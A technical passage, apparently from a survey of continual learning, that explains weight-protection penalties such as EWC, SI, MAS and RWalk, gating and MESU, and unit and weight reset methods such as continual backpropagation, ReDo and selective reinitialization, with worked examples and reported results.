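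Their own method, memory-aware synapses (MAS), measures how sensitive the network's output is to each weight, without using the loss:

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \left| \frac{\partial \lVert f(x_k) \rVert^2}{\partial w} \right|.$$

Here $f(x_k)$ is the vector of outputs for input $x_k$. Squaring its length gives one number per input, so each input needs only one backward pass. The measure does not vanish when the loss is near its minimum. If the output in the two-class example is the logit of 10, its square has a derivative of 20 with respect to each weight. Because MAS needs no labels, a deployed system can compute importance from the inputs it receives. A model for a fixed surveillance camera, for instance, could forget viewing angles that never appear in its footage. But without labels, MAS cannot distinguish correct outputs from wrong ones, so it also protects weights that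 produce errors.

### Combining the measures, and the price of protection

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, combined the Fisher information with a path score. Their method, RWalk, uses $\Omega = F + s$, with

$$s = \sum_t \frac{\text{fall in loss due to the weight}}{\tfrac{1}{2} F_t (\Delta w_t)^2 + \epsilon}.$$

The first term in the denominator approximates how much the weight's movement changed the network's predicted probabilities. The score is high if a small change in the predictions greatly reduced the loss. RWalk sets negative scores to zero and scales $F$ and $s$ to between 0 and 1. It updates $F$ as a moving average during training, so it doesn't need EWC's extra pass.

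SI and MAS add up importance over tasks, so their penalties on changing weights keep growing. RWalk counters this by averaging the old path score equally with the new one after each task, which halves the influence of every earlier task. According to *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* (2024), EWC stores a separate set of anchor weights for each task, while SI and MAS keep a single set and replace it after every task.

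| Method | Importance $\Omega$ | When the learner computes it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | Fisher information | In a separate pass after each task | Task boundaries; anchors and importances for every task, or a merged set |
| SI | Fall in loss ÷ squared distance moved | $\omega$ during training, $\Omega$ at the task's end | Task boundaries; one set of anchors |
| MAS | Sensitivity of the output | After each task, on any inputs | Task boundaries; one set of anchors; no labels |
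| RWalk | Fisher information + path score | During training, fixed at the task's end | Task boundaries; one set of anchors |

Chaudhry and colleagues also measured how much protecting weights hinders new learning. They define *intransigence*, a network's inability to learn a new task, as the gap in accuracy on that task between the network and one trained on all the data together. Their network learned the ten digits in five pairs. EWC and SI both reached 99.3% accuracy when the network was given the pair each image came from. When it had to choose among all ten digits, EWC reached 55.8%, against 38.0% without protection. EWC cut average forgetting from 62 percentage points to 8, but it raised intransigence on the final pair from 29 points to 77. Storing ten images of each earlier digit brought EWC's intransigence down to 22 points and its accuracy up to 79.7%, but a streaming learner cannot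 store past examples.

The best penalty strengths in these experiments were 75,000 on digits and 3 million on photographs for EWC, compared with 0.1 and 10 for SI. The difference is probably due in part to EWC's shrinking Fisher information. A value of $\kappa$ that works for one measure therefore can't be used to predict the right value for another.

### Penalties for a stream

A streaming learner does not know when a task ends, so it cannot tell when to save an anchor. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' Atari agent inferred the current game from the screen images, and telling it the true game improved its score only modestly. But this approach works only if the tasks are separate. In *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks*, Bonnet, Cottart and colleagues (2025) split each of 11 image-classification tasks into 16 pieces and interleaved them. EWC and SI, which updated their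 importances at each boundary, degraded sharply.

Elsayed and Mahmood replaced the boundaries with moving averages. At every step, their streaming versions of the four methods apply

$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha\left[g + \kappa\,\Omega\,(w - \bar{w})\right].$$

The anchor $\bar{w}$ is an exponentially decaying average of the weight's own past values, with decay rate $\beta_w$. The second term in the brackets is the slope of the penalty, with the factor 2 absorbed into $\kappa$. The importance is also a running quantity:

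- Streaming EWC averages squared gradients, which makes it a version of the empirical Fisher.
- Streaming MAS averages gradient magnitudes.
- Streaming SI averages the gradient times the weight's last movement, with the sign chosen so that a fall in loss counts as positive, and divides by the square of the average movement.
- Streaming RWalk adds the squared-gradient average to a path score that it averages with a decay rate of 0.5.

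The original RWalk halves old path scores once per task, while the streaming version halves them at every step. After ten steps, a score has less than a thousandth of its original influence, so almost all the long-term memory has to come from the squared gradients.

How fast the anchor moves matters as much as the importance. With decay rate $\beta_w$, the anchor averages the weights over roughly the last $1/(1 - \beta_w)$ steps. On label-permuted EMNIST, where old features remain useful, the best setting for streaming EWC was $\beta_w = 0.9999$ with $\kappa = 1$, so the anchor averaged over about four tasks. On input-permuted digits, where old features are useless, the best setting was $\beta_w = 0.99$ with $\kappa = 0.001$. The anchor then covered about a fiftieth of a task, and the penalty was close to zero, so the weights had almost no protection.

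An anchor that moves too fast gives no protection. Bonnet and colleagues tested a simple streaming variant of EWC that treats every sample as a new task, so its anchor is always the most recent weight. This variant forgot severely over 200 pixel permutations.

One way to avoid choosing a single speed is to use several anchors. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses* (Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath, 2018) applies a model by Benna and Fusi in which each synapse has a chain of variables. The variables behave like the liquid levels in a row of beakers joined by tubes, and the level in the first beaker is the weight. Training changes that level, and liquid then flows between neighbouring beakers until their levels match. Each beaker is wider than the one before and has a narrower tube to the next, so its timescale is about four times as long. The trace of an old update therefore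 shrinks roughly as one over the square root of time. After 10,000 steps, about a hundredth of it remains, whereas an exponential average with a memory of 1,000 steps would retain less than a ten-thousandth.

Kaplanis and colleagues tested this on agents that had to find a reward in a grid of 100 squares. The reward switched between opposite corners every 10,000 episodes. All the agents took a long time to find it after the first switch, but after later switches the agents with chains relearned the route much faster than the agent without them, even though they weren't told when the reward had moved. But the basic chain has no importance measure, so it consolidates every weight at the same rate. It also uses more memory than a streaming penalty. Their deep network stored 30 variables for each parameter, while a streaming penalty stores three (weight, anchor and importance).

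### Penalty and gate on one weight

A *gate* protects a weight by shrinking its updates. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) describes an early example, a 2020 method by Özgün and colleagues that builds on MAS and makes each weight's learning rate depend on its importance. UPGD also uses a gate, based on each weight's utility.

Suppose a useful weight has the value 2 and the step size is 0.1. New data produce a gradient of 1 for four steps and zero after that. In the table, the penalty has $\kappa\Omega = 5$ and an anchor fixed at 2. The gate multiplies every update by 0.2.

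| Step | Gradient | No protection | Penalty | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2.000 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.900 | 1.900 | 1.980 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.800 | 1.850 | 1.960 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.700 | 1.825 | 1.940 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.600 | 1.813 | 1.920 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.600 | 1.906 | 1.920 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.600 | 1.953 | 1.920 |

The penalty has no effect on the first step, because the weight is still at its anchor. Its pull then grows until it balances the gradient at a distance of $g/(\kappa\Omega)$ from the anchor, here 0.2. Once the gradient stops, the weight returns to the anchor. The gate takes effect from the first step, and in four steps the weight moves less than half as far as it does under the penalty, but it doesn't return when the gradient stops.

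Whether the penalty or the gate works better depends on how long the disturbance lasts. A single outlier with a gradient of 10 moves the weight to 1.0 under the penalty and to 1.8 under the gate, but the penalty undoes most of its larger error within a few steps. If the gradient stays at 10, it outweighs the penalty and pulls the weight to zero. If the gradient stays at 1, the penalty holds the weight above 1.8 indefinitely, while the gate lets it drift past 1.8 after ten steps and reach zero after a hundred.

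A gate with a fixed setting delays forgetting in a single weight but does not prevent it. In a network, the delay can be enough, because other weights may solve the new task before the gated weight moves far. Suppose the new task requires the sum of two weights to fall by 1.2, and only the first weight has the gate. Both get the same gradient, but the gate cuts the first weight's updates to a fifth, so the first falls by 0.2 and the second by 1.0. The error is then zero and both stop changing. A fixed-anchor penalty on the first weight would eventually protect it better, because it would keep pulling that weight back to its anchor while the second made up the difference.

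In a stream, however, the anchor moves too. If the gradient stays constant, the weight and its anchor eventually drift at the same speed, which is

$$\frac{\alpha g}{1 + \alpha\kappa\Omega/(1 - \beta_w)}$$

per step. For the weight in the table with $\beta_w = 0.99$, this is a fifty-first of the unprotected speed. When the gradient stops, the weight can recover only the distance to its anchor, about 0.2, however far the two have travelled. Over long periods, the streaming penalty therefore acts much like a gate.

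The penalty is also harder to keep stable than a gate. With a fixed anchor and no gradient, each step multiplies the weight's distance from the anchor by $1 - \alpha\kappa\Omega$. If $\alpha\kappa\Omega$ exceeds 2, the weight overshoots the anchor by more at each step, so the most important weights, which have the largest $\Omega$, are the most likely to become unstable. A gate between 0 and 1 doesn't cause this instability because it never makes a step larger.

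### Certainty as a step size

In neuroscience, *metaplasticity* means that experience alters how readily a synapse changes. A gate is a simple form of metaplasticity. *Unipolar Neuron Networks Trained by Recirculation for Reward-Based Continual Learning* (Leon, 2026) lowers the learning rate of synapses that recently changed strongly, without keeping copies of earlier weights. Like SI, this rule probably fails to protect useful weights that never had to change.

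Bonnet and colleagues derive the gate from uncertainty instead. In their method, metaplasticity from synaptic uncertainty (MESU), each weight is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the network draws values from these curves to make predictions. With $C$ for the average loss over such draws, the mean changes by

$$\Delta\mu = -\sigma^2\,\frac{\partial C}{\partial \mu} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N\sigma_0^2}\,(\mu_0 - \mu).$$

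The variance $\sigma^2$ takes the place of the step size, so an uncertain weight moves quickly and a certain one slowly. The second term pulls the mean gently towards a starting value $\mu_0$, where $\sigma_0$ is the starting standard deviation and $N$ is the number of recent batches that the network should remember. A similar rule updates $\sigma$. On steady data, the variance settles at

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{Nh + 1/\sigma_0^2},$$

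where $h$ is the curvature. With $N = 100$ and $\sigma_0 = 1$, a weight with a curvature of 1 ends up with a step size of about 0.01, and a weight with no curvature has a step size of 1. The sensitivity that stiffens the spring in EWC thus reduces the step size in MESU.

The finite memory $N$ keeps the network from freezing. If $N$ is infinite, $\sigma^2$ falls towards zero as training continues, and eventually every weight that matters stops changing. Bonnet and colleagues call this *catastrophic remembering*. They compared MESU with an earlier Bayesian method that never forgets, using a small network and 200 pixel permutations. By the end, the earlier method could reach only about 70% accuracy on a new permutation. MESU averaged 91.3% on the five most recent ones, against 88.5% for a version of EWC and 87.0% for SI, both of which were given the task boundaries. But the earlier method had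 a higher average than MESU over all 200 tasks, so a finite memory is an advantage only if recent tasks matter more than old ones. MESU also needs extra computation to sample the weights.

### Why protection does not revive a dead unit

Protection leaves unimportant weights free to change, but gradient descent can't change a weight whose gradient is zero. For example, a ReLU unit with a single input between 0 and 1, an incoming weight of 0.5 and a bias of −3 has an incoming sum of at most −2.5. The unit is dead, meaning it always outputs zero, so its incoming weight and bias get no gradient. Its outgoing weights get none either, because their gradient is multiplied by the unit's output.

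When a unit's gradients are zero, all the importance measures based on them are zero too. A penalty then adds nothing to the zero gradient, and a fully open gate multiplies it by one, so the unit doesn't change even though neither method restricts it. This fits what Elsayed and Mahmood observed on input-permuted digits, where methods that only protect weights kept losing accuracy while the share of inactive units rose.

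A penalty can revive a dead unit if the unit was important before a large update killed it, because the penalty may still pull its weights strongly towards anchor values from when it was active. In the streaming form, revival becomes less likely as the importance decays and the anchor drifts towards the dead weights. A unit that was never important gets no such pull.

MESU has two features that could help revive dead units, though Bonnet and colleagues did not test this. Its pull towards the starting value does not depend on the loss gradient, so it can move a bias of −3 back towards zero. A dead unit's weights also become more uncertain, so the network draws their values from a wider range, and some of those draws may switch the unit on and let a gradient through.

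## Resetting low-utility units

A dead unit gets no gradient, but the learner can still replace its weights. *Continual backpropagation* takes ordinary gradient steps and, throughout training, also gives the least useful units new random weights. Dohare, Sutton and Mahmood (2021) introduced the method in *Continual Backprop* as gradient descent with "persistent randomness", whereas standard training uses randomness only once, to set the starting weights. They motivate the method by reasoning that a new network and one that has lost plasticity differ only in their weights, so the random starting weights must have properties that help learning.

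Searching for features by trial and error is a much older idea. In a *generate-and-test* method, a generator proposes new features, often at random, while a tester scores the existing ones and discards the worst. Dohare and colleagues trace the approach from Selfridge's Pandemonium of 1959 to Mahmood and Sutton's *Representation search through generate and test* (2013). In continual backpropagation, the generator draws weights from the distribution used to initialize the network, and the tester is a utility score. Gradient descent then improves the remaining features.

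### How continual backpropagation works

The score is the contribution utility. For a unit with output $h$ and outgoing weights $w_k$, the learner updates a running average at every step:

$$u \leftarrow \eta u + (1 - \eta)\,|h| \sum_k |w_k|.$$

Dohare and colleagues set the decay rate $\eta$ to 0.99 in all their experiments. Suppose that on one sample a unit outputs 0.5 and has outgoing weights of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3. Its contribution is 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3) = 0.3. Removing the unit would change the incoming sums of the three units it feeds by 0.1, 0.05 and 0.15, which also add up to 0.3. The contribution utility is therefore the average total change that removing the unit would cause in the incoming sums of the next layer.

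After each gradient step, the algorithm does the following in every hidden layer:

1. It adds one to each unit's age and updates each unit's utility.
2. It counts the *mature* units, whose age exceeds a *maturity threshold* $m$.
3. It multiplies this count by the *replacement rate* $\rho$ and adds the result to a running total.
4. When the total passes 1, it picks the mature unit with the lowest utility and subtracts 1 from the total.
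5. It draws new incoming weights for that unit from the starting distribution, and sets its outgoing weights, utility and age to zero.

Because the outgoing weights are zero, the new unit sends nothing to the next layer, whatever its incoming weights are. Resetting changes the network's output only by removing the old unit's contribution, and the algorithm selected that unit because its contribution was small. If the old unit was dead, the output does not change.

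A newly reset unit has zero outgoing weights and therefore zero utility, so without protection the algorithm would pick it again at the next reset. It also learns slowly at first, because the gradient reaches its incoming weights only through its outgoing weights, which have to grow first. If the unit outputs 1 and the gradient at a unit it feeds is −0.5, one update with a step size of 0.01 raises the connecting weight from 0 to 0.005. The maturity threshold protects the unit from being reset while its contribution grows. If its random incoming weights leave it inactive, its utility stays at zero, and the algorithm will probably reset it again once it matures.

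The replacement rate is usually very small. With 100 mature units and $\rho = 0.0001$, the running total grows by 0.01 per step, so the algorithm resets one unit about every 100 steps. If 25 of the 100 units are dead, resetting them all takes about 2,500 steps. The algorithm resets units at the same rate even when every unit is useful, because it always replaces the lowest-ranked one.

A higher rate or a longer protection period also increases the share of young units in the layer. The share of units below the maturity threshold settles at about $\rho m / (1 + \rho m)$. With $\rho = 0.0001$, the share is 9% for a threshold of 1,000 steps and 50% for a threshold of 10,000.

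### Long sequences of image tasks

Dohare and colleagues tested whether a network can keep learning by turning ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a series of two-class tasks called *Continual ImageNet*. One task might be to tell cats from houses, and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. For each task, they trained the network with 250 passes through 1,200 images, then tested it on 200 new ones. Tasks stay equally hard on average, so a lasting fall in accuracy indicates lost plasticity. They also set the network's output weights to zero whenever the task changed, which gave it a hint about the switch.

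With standard training, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, according to the preprint, which is about the level of a linear network (one with no hidden layers). In the later *Nature* paper, the early accuracy is up to 88%. With some step sizes, accuracy was good for two tasks and then fell, while with others it rose for a time first, but it always ended near or below the linear network's accuracy.

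Continual backpropagation maintained its accuracy over 5,000 tasks and did best of the methods tested. Its final accuracy was only slightly above that of a new network, but it learned much faster. On the 5,000th task, it reached its best accuracy after ten passes through the data (120 updates), while a new network needed about 125 passes (1,500 updates). The surviving units had evidently kept features useful for new classes.

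On Continual ImageNet, L2 regularization let the network keep improving for at least 5,000 tasks. This penalty on large weights acts much like weight decay and adds no randomness, so the Continual ImageNet experiments do not establish Dohare and colleagues' conclusion that gradient descent is not enough and that sustained learning needs a random component.

In an experiment with permuted digits, a network with three hidden layers of 2,000 units learned 800 pixel permutations in sequence. It saw each of 60,000 images once per permutation and was not told when the permutation changed. L2 regularization stopped the weights from growing, but units kept dying, the effective rank kept falling and accuracy still declined. With Adam, about 60% of the units died. Shrink and perturb, which combines weight decay with noise in every weight, prevented almost all of the decline, but only for a narrow range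 of noise levels. Continual backpropagation showed no decline over a wide range of replacement rates and left almost no dead units. It also did better than restarting the network for every permutation.

In the experiment that grew from five image classes to 100, shrink and perturb reduced the loss of plasticity, while continual backpropagation eliminated it and reached a final accuracy of 76.13%. The best replacement rate was 0.00001, which meant about one reset every 200 updates in the 512-unit last layer. Training ran for roughly a million updates, enough for more than 5,000 resets in that layer, or an average of about ten per unit. The resets were probably spread unevenly, since a unit with consistently high utility would never have been chosen.

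### Walking with changing friction

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward, requires more plasticity because the agent's behaviour changes the data it sees. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Every 2 million steps, they changed the friction between its feet and the floor. PPO did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. Adjusting Adam's averaging rates helped, but performance still fell with successive changes. PPO with continual backpropagation and mild L2 regularization lost little or no plasticity.

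Standard PPO eventually failed even with constant friction. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode. Most of the network's units had become dormant. Typical experiments on this task stop after 3 million steps, before the collapse would appear. With continual backpropagation and L2 regularization, the ant kept improving for all 50 million steps. The same combination also prevented the decline in two other walking tasks, in runs of up to 100 million steps.

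These runs combined continual backpropagation with L2 regularization, because without it performance depended heavily on the settings. L2 regularization alone avoided the decline only with a penalty ten times as strong as the one that worked with resets, and the resulting small weights kept the agent from committing to good behaviour.

The combined method was still sensitive to the replacement rate, though not to the maturity threshold. It used a rate of 0.0001 and a threshold of 10,000, so by the formula above, about half of each layer's units would have been below the threshold at any time, compared with about 1% in the picture experiment.

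### Choosing units by inactivity

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reset units according to how active they are. Their method, ReDo (short for "recycling dormant neurons"), gives each unit $i$ the score

$$s_i = \frac{\text{average of } |h_i| \text{ over a set of inputs}}{\text{mean of these averages over the layer}}.$$

A unit is *dormant* if its score is at or below a threshold $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.1$, a dormant unit's average output is at most a tenth of the layer's mean. At regular intervals, ReDo draws new incoming weights for all dormant units and sets their outgoing weights to zero. When $\tau = 0$, it resets only units that output nothing, so the network's output stays the same.

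Sokar and colleagues first studied such dormant units in DQN, an agent that learns to predict the future score from each possible action in a video game. Their number rose steadily during training, and units that became dormant usually stayed dormant. Removing them as they appeared did not affect the agent's play. To find the cause, Sokar and colleagues trained one image classifier with fixed labels and another whose labels they periodically reshuffled. The number of dormant units fell in the first network and jumped at each reshuffle in the second. An agent that learned from a fixed set of recorded games also developed dormant units, unless its learning targets were fixed too. Changing targets therefore seem to matter more than changing inputs, at least in this setting.

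Training more often on each piece of experience also produced more dormant units, and the agents' performance collapsed. With ReDo, DQN avoided the collapse across 17 Atari games and benefited from the extra training. A dormancy threshold of 0.1 worked better than zero, so resetting some units that were still slightly active helped.

Inactivity and contribution can give opposite rankings. The table shows three units in a layer where the mean output is 1.

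| Unit | Average output | Sum of outgoing weight sizes | Contribution | ReDo score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, strongly connected | 0.05 | 20 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Active, weakly connected | 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 |
| Dead | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods would reset the dead unit. With $\tau = 0.1$, ReDo would also reset the quiet unit, although that unit affects the next layer 50 times as much as the active one. Continual backpropagation would choose the active unit next. Like weight magnitude, ReDo's score depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights raises its ReDo score but doesn't change its contribution to the next layer.

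The methods also differ in how many units they reset. ReDo may reset none of a layer's units or many at once, depending on how many are dormant, whereas continual backpropagation resets units at a steady rate. In a preliminary comparison on the ant task, Dohare and colleagues tried 15 combinations of threshold and interval for ReDo. Even with the best one, performance declined over time and was worse than with L2 regularization alone. This is limited evidence against ReDo, which its developers had tested mainly on agents that learn from large stores of past experience.

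### When the score or the rate does not fit

A fixed replacement rate is higher than necessary when the data are stable and may be too low after a sudden change. *Revisiting Clustering of Neural Bandits* (Su, Dai and Zhang, 2025) adjusts the rate automatically in recommendation systems. Such a system suggests an item and records only the user's response to that item. The method compares predicted with observed responses and raises the replacement rate when the difference suggests that preferences have shifted. Su and colleagues added it to four algorithms and tested them on six datasets. Over 10,000 rounds, it reduced *regret*, the reward lost by not choosing the best item, by up to 12.82% and added a few milliseconds per round.

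They also prove that regret over $T$ rounds with $S$ abrupt changes grows roughly as $\sqrt{TS}$. Average regret per round is therefore guaranteed to shrink only if changes become rarer. If preferences change every 200 rounds, $S = T/200$ and the bound is proportional to $T$. Steady regret under regular changes therefore doesn't show that a network has lost plasticity, because even a network that fully recovered would lose some reward after each change.

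The utility score may need to change with the type of unit. For its simulated robots, *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* uses the version for tanh units, which replaces the output size $|h|$ with $1 - h^2$. This can penalize informative units. A unit that switches between −0.99 and 0.99 can carry a yes-or-no signal, but its factor is only about 0.02. A unit that always outputs zero contributes nothing, but its factor is 1, which gives it the highest score possible given its outgoing weights.

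The robots began with a pretrained network and practised the familiar task for 500,000 steps. Then the task or the robot changed, and learning continued for 1.5 million steps, with each sample used once. The table gives success rates after the change with and without continual backpropagation, averaged over five runs. The first three rows are for a four-legged robot walking to a goal.

| Change | Mean, no resets | Mean, resets | Peak, no resets | Peak, resets |
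|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken leg | 74.7% | 69.7% | 96.8% | 92.0% |
| Goal moved | 18.1% | 24.6% | 65.6% | 60.4% |
| Slippery floor | 9.7% | 14.7% | 36.8% | 34.4% |
| Arm pushing a cube, goal moved | 23.4% | 11.0% | 49.6% | 39.6% |
| Humanoid carrying a box, impaired joints | 5.9% | 6.7% | 14.8% | 15.2% |

Resets raised the mean success rate in three cases, but these gains were small compared with the variation between runs. The loss in the cube task was much clearer. When the walking goal moved, the robot with resets recovered first, but its performance had also deteriorated the most before the move. One possible reason is that the rewritten score exposed useful saturated units to resets. For the arm and the humanoid, learning stayed stable only with a lower replacement rate. Plasticity also has little time to decline when the task changes only once after pretraining, so resets had less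 lost plasticity to restore than in the long image experiments.

*Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) modifies the score in another way, replacing the size of a unit's output with how far the output typically varies from its average. A unit that always outputs 3 through a weight of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the next unit's incoming sum. Under the ordinary contribution utility, this unit counts as useful, but a bias of 1.5 would have the same effect. Its modified utility is zero, and when the algorithm resets such a unit, it adjusts the next layer's biases to make up for the lost constant.

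Seth and colleagues tested this version in a grid world where an agent gathers and combines objects to make a requested item. The agent trained on ten collections of tasks in turn. With 16 map layouts and 16 kinds of recipe per collection, its success rate at the end of a collection rose from about 69% on the first to 94% on the tenth. With 256 of each, the rate rose only from 79% to 81% after the third collection. Continual backpropagation did not restore the improvement, and neither did returning to earlier tasks or using a larger network.

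Yet the agent was still learning. In the most varied condition, its success on the first collection rose from 77% to 93% after it trained on the other nine. Seth and colleagues suggest that training kept refining what the collections had in common at the expense of what was specific to each. If so, the units were still active, and replacing the weakest ones did not address the problem.

### Useful units still change

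Continual backpropagation resets only low-utility units. It still applies the ordinary gradient step to every weight, whatever the unit's utility, so new training can overwrite useful units.

Dohare and colleagues state that the method does not address forgetting and that its utility measure reflects only the current data. With $\eta = 0.99$, a contribution from 500 updates ago has less than 1% of its original influence, so a unit useful only for an earlier task can soon become a candidate for a reset. Their main image experiments do not measure how much forgetting these resets cause. Continual ImageNet seldom repeats a task, the permuted-digit score covers only the current permutation, and the 100-class experiment keeps all the old classes in the training data.

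One way around the problem is to combine resets with a separate means of protection. *CBPNet* (Shao, Diao and colleagues, 2025) does this for small devices that cannot store old data. It freezes a large pretrained image network so that new training cannot overwrite it. For each task, it learns *prompts*, small sets of trainable numbers that steer the frozen network. It also adds a small trainable block before the final classifier and applies continual backpropagation only to that block. The trainable parts have about 150,000 parameters, less than 0.2% of the frozen network's 86 million.

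In this block, the utility uses the absolute value of the *sum* of a unit's outgoing weights instead of the sum of their absolute values. Outgoing weights of 1 and −1 then cancel, so a unit that raises one output and lowers another can get a utility of zero, even though the classifier may depend on that contrast.

After ten tasks made from CIFAR-100, the system reached 86.31% accuracy, compared with 85.30% for the same prompt method without the block. On ImageNet-R, a harder set of images, the system reached 69.41%, while the method without the block reached 67.74% in the main comparison and 68.13% in a separate test of the components. Shao and colleagues attribute these gains to restored plasticity, but they did not test the block with resets turned off, so the gains could also come from the extra trainable layer.

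The block helped little against forgetting when the components were tested separately. Shao and colleagues first trained the network on the CIFAR-100 tasks in sequence with neither the block nor the prompts, and its final accuracy was 33.41%. Adding only the block raised this to 41.29%, while adding only the prompts raised it to 85.30%.

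## Resetting individual weights

Continual backpropagation and ReDo reset a whole unit at a time, including any connections that are still useful. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues compared unit and weight resets and introduced *selective weight reinitialization*, which resets individual weights, so it can replace a unit's useless connections and keep the rest.

At regular intervals, the algorithm scores the weights in each layer and resets the lowest. Anyone who uses it has five choices to make:

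- the utility, which is either the magnitude $|w|$ or the absolute first-order utility $|gw|$, computed on the current batch of data;
- the pruning rule, which decides which utilities count as low;
- the new value, which is either a fresh draw from the layer's starting distribution (*resampling*) or the mean of that distribution, usually zero;
- the frequency, set by the number of updates $\tau$ between resets;
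- the fraction $k$, which controls how many weights the pruning rule selects.

The *proportional* rule always resets a share $k$ of the layer's weights. The *threshold* rule resets every weight whose utility is at most $k$ times the layer's mean utility. Suppose a layer has four weights with utilities of 0.1, 0.2, 1.0 and 2.7, which average 1. With $k = 0.15$, the threshold rule resets only the first weight. If all four utilities were equal, it would reset none. The proportional rule with $k = 0.25$ resets one weight in both cases. With $k = 0.3$, the share is 1.2 weights, so the algorithm resets one and adds a second with probability 0.2.

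Under the threshold rule, one extreme utility can raise the mean and therefore the cutoff. If the largest utility in the example were 27 instead of 2.7, the cutoff would rise to about 1.06 and the rule would reset the other three weights, even though their own utilities had not changed. Both rules compare weights only within a layer, so neither tends to favour the last layer as a global ranking does.

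### Which utility and which new value

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested the variants on a sequence of 1,000 tasks, each a pixel permutation of handwritten digits. The network had three hidden layers of 100 ReLU units each. It saw each image once per task, in batches of 30, which made 2,000 updates per task. The results are averages over 30 runs.

With $|gw|$ as the utility and resampling, the network kept its plasticity under both pruning rules, and the threshold rule did slightly better. Resetting weights to the mean slowed the decline in accuracy but did not stop it. Using magnitude as the utility helped only slightly with the proportional rule and not at all with the threshold rule.

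These choices can determine whether a dead unit recovers. In the earlier example, the input is between 0 and 1, the incoming weight is 0.5 and the bias is −3. A magnitude score protects the bias because it is large, which keeps the unit dead. With $|gw|$, both parameters score zero because their gradients are zero, so the algorithm resets them. If it redraws them from their initial distributions and biases start at zero, the new bias is zero and the new incoming weight has an even chance of being positive, which would make the unit active again. Resetting to the mean instead sets both parameters to zero. The unit then still outputs zero, and standard software sets the ReLU gradient to zero at that point, so the unit remains dead.

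The best settings for the threshold rule, $\tau = 2{,}048$ and $k = 0.00001$, fit this account. With these settings, the algorithm reset weights about once per task, and only those whose utility was below a hundred-thousandth of the layer's mean. A cutoff that low selects mainly weights with almost no gradient, such as those into and out of dead units. For these units, resetting weights comes close to resetting the whole unit. But resampling also gives the unit random outgoing weights, so a revived unit immediately adds noise to the next layer, whereas continual backpropagation sets those weights to zero.

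The algorithm also scores weights on a single batch of 30 images and keeps no utility trace. A weight from a pixel that is dark in all 30 images therefore looks useless, even if it matters for other images.

### Small networks and layer normalization

The main comparison used four networks, two with 100 units per hidden layer and two with ten. One network of each size used *layer normalization*, which subtracts the mean of a layer's outputs from each output, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, normally include it.

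| Hidden layers | Continual backpropagation | ReDo | Selective weight reinitialization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | Stable | Stable | Stable |
| 100 units, normalized | Lost plasticity | Lower accuracy than weight resets | Stable, best of all methods |
| 10 units | Fell early, then stable | Fell early, then stable | Stable |
| 10 units, normalized | Much worse than with 100 units | Much worse than with 100 units | Stable, best of all methods |

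The result for small networks makes sense because resetting one unit in a layer of ten removes a tenth of the layer's features. Resetting a single first-layer weight usually changes little, since each first-layer unit in these networks has 784 incoming weights.

Normalization makes unit resets more disruptive because each unit's normalized output depends on the outputs of the whole layer. Suppose four units output 0, 1, 2 and 3, and normalization follows the activation function, as it did in these tests. Before the learned scale and shift, the last unit's normalized output is 1.34. If a reset turns the dead first unit into one that outputs 4, the last unit's normalized output falls to 0.45, although its own weights haven't changed. The new unit therefore alters what every other unit sends, even with its outgoing weights at zero. A single unit affects the mean more in a small layer, which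 fits the especially poor results with ten units.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they found that the weights grew and the gradients shrank in networks trained with continual backpropagation and layer normalization. Normalization cancels any overall increase in a layer's incoming weights, so larger weights do not strengthen the output. They only make each gradient step proportionally smaller, which slows learning.

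Every method was tuned separately for each network. In the small normalized network, continual backpropagation worked best when it hardly reset anything. Its best replacement rate was 0.00001, or one reset per layer every 10,000 updates (five tasks). In both normalized networks, even the worst settings tried for weight resets did better than the unit resets.

Simple baselines were harder to beat. L2 regularization and shrink-and-perturb also kept accuracy roughly level in the 100-unit network without normalization. Weight resets matched or beat L2 regularization in three of the four networks, and they beat shrink-and-perturb in the two with normalization. Results also depended on the optimizer. With AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, all three reset methods did equally well in the 100-unit network, while accuracy declined slightly with both baselines. None of these tests measured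 forgetting, which Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues expect resets to make worse.

### A vision transformer

They then tested a *vision transformer*, which divides an image into patches and combines information from them in *attention* layers. The network had about 14 million parameters and learned CIFAR-100 in the same 20 stages as Dohare and colleagues' image classifier, with the number of classes growing from five to 100. At each stage they compared it with a new network, averaging the results over 20 runs.

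Before they could compare reset methods, they had to fix a fault in the normalization. Its learned scale shrank drastically over the stages, and a scale near zero shrinks the gradients passing back through the layer, so earlier layers hardly learn. L2 regularization was probably responsible, because it pulled every parameter towards zero, and the shrinkage stopped when they exempted the normalization from the penalty. They obtained better accuracy by writing the scale as $1 + \gamma$ and applying the penalty to $\gamma$, which pulls the scale towards one instead of zero. This reduced the gap to the new network at the final stage from nearly 10% to 4%, so this one type of parameter caused more than half of the apparent loss of plasticity. Without the fix, no reset method narrowed the gap.

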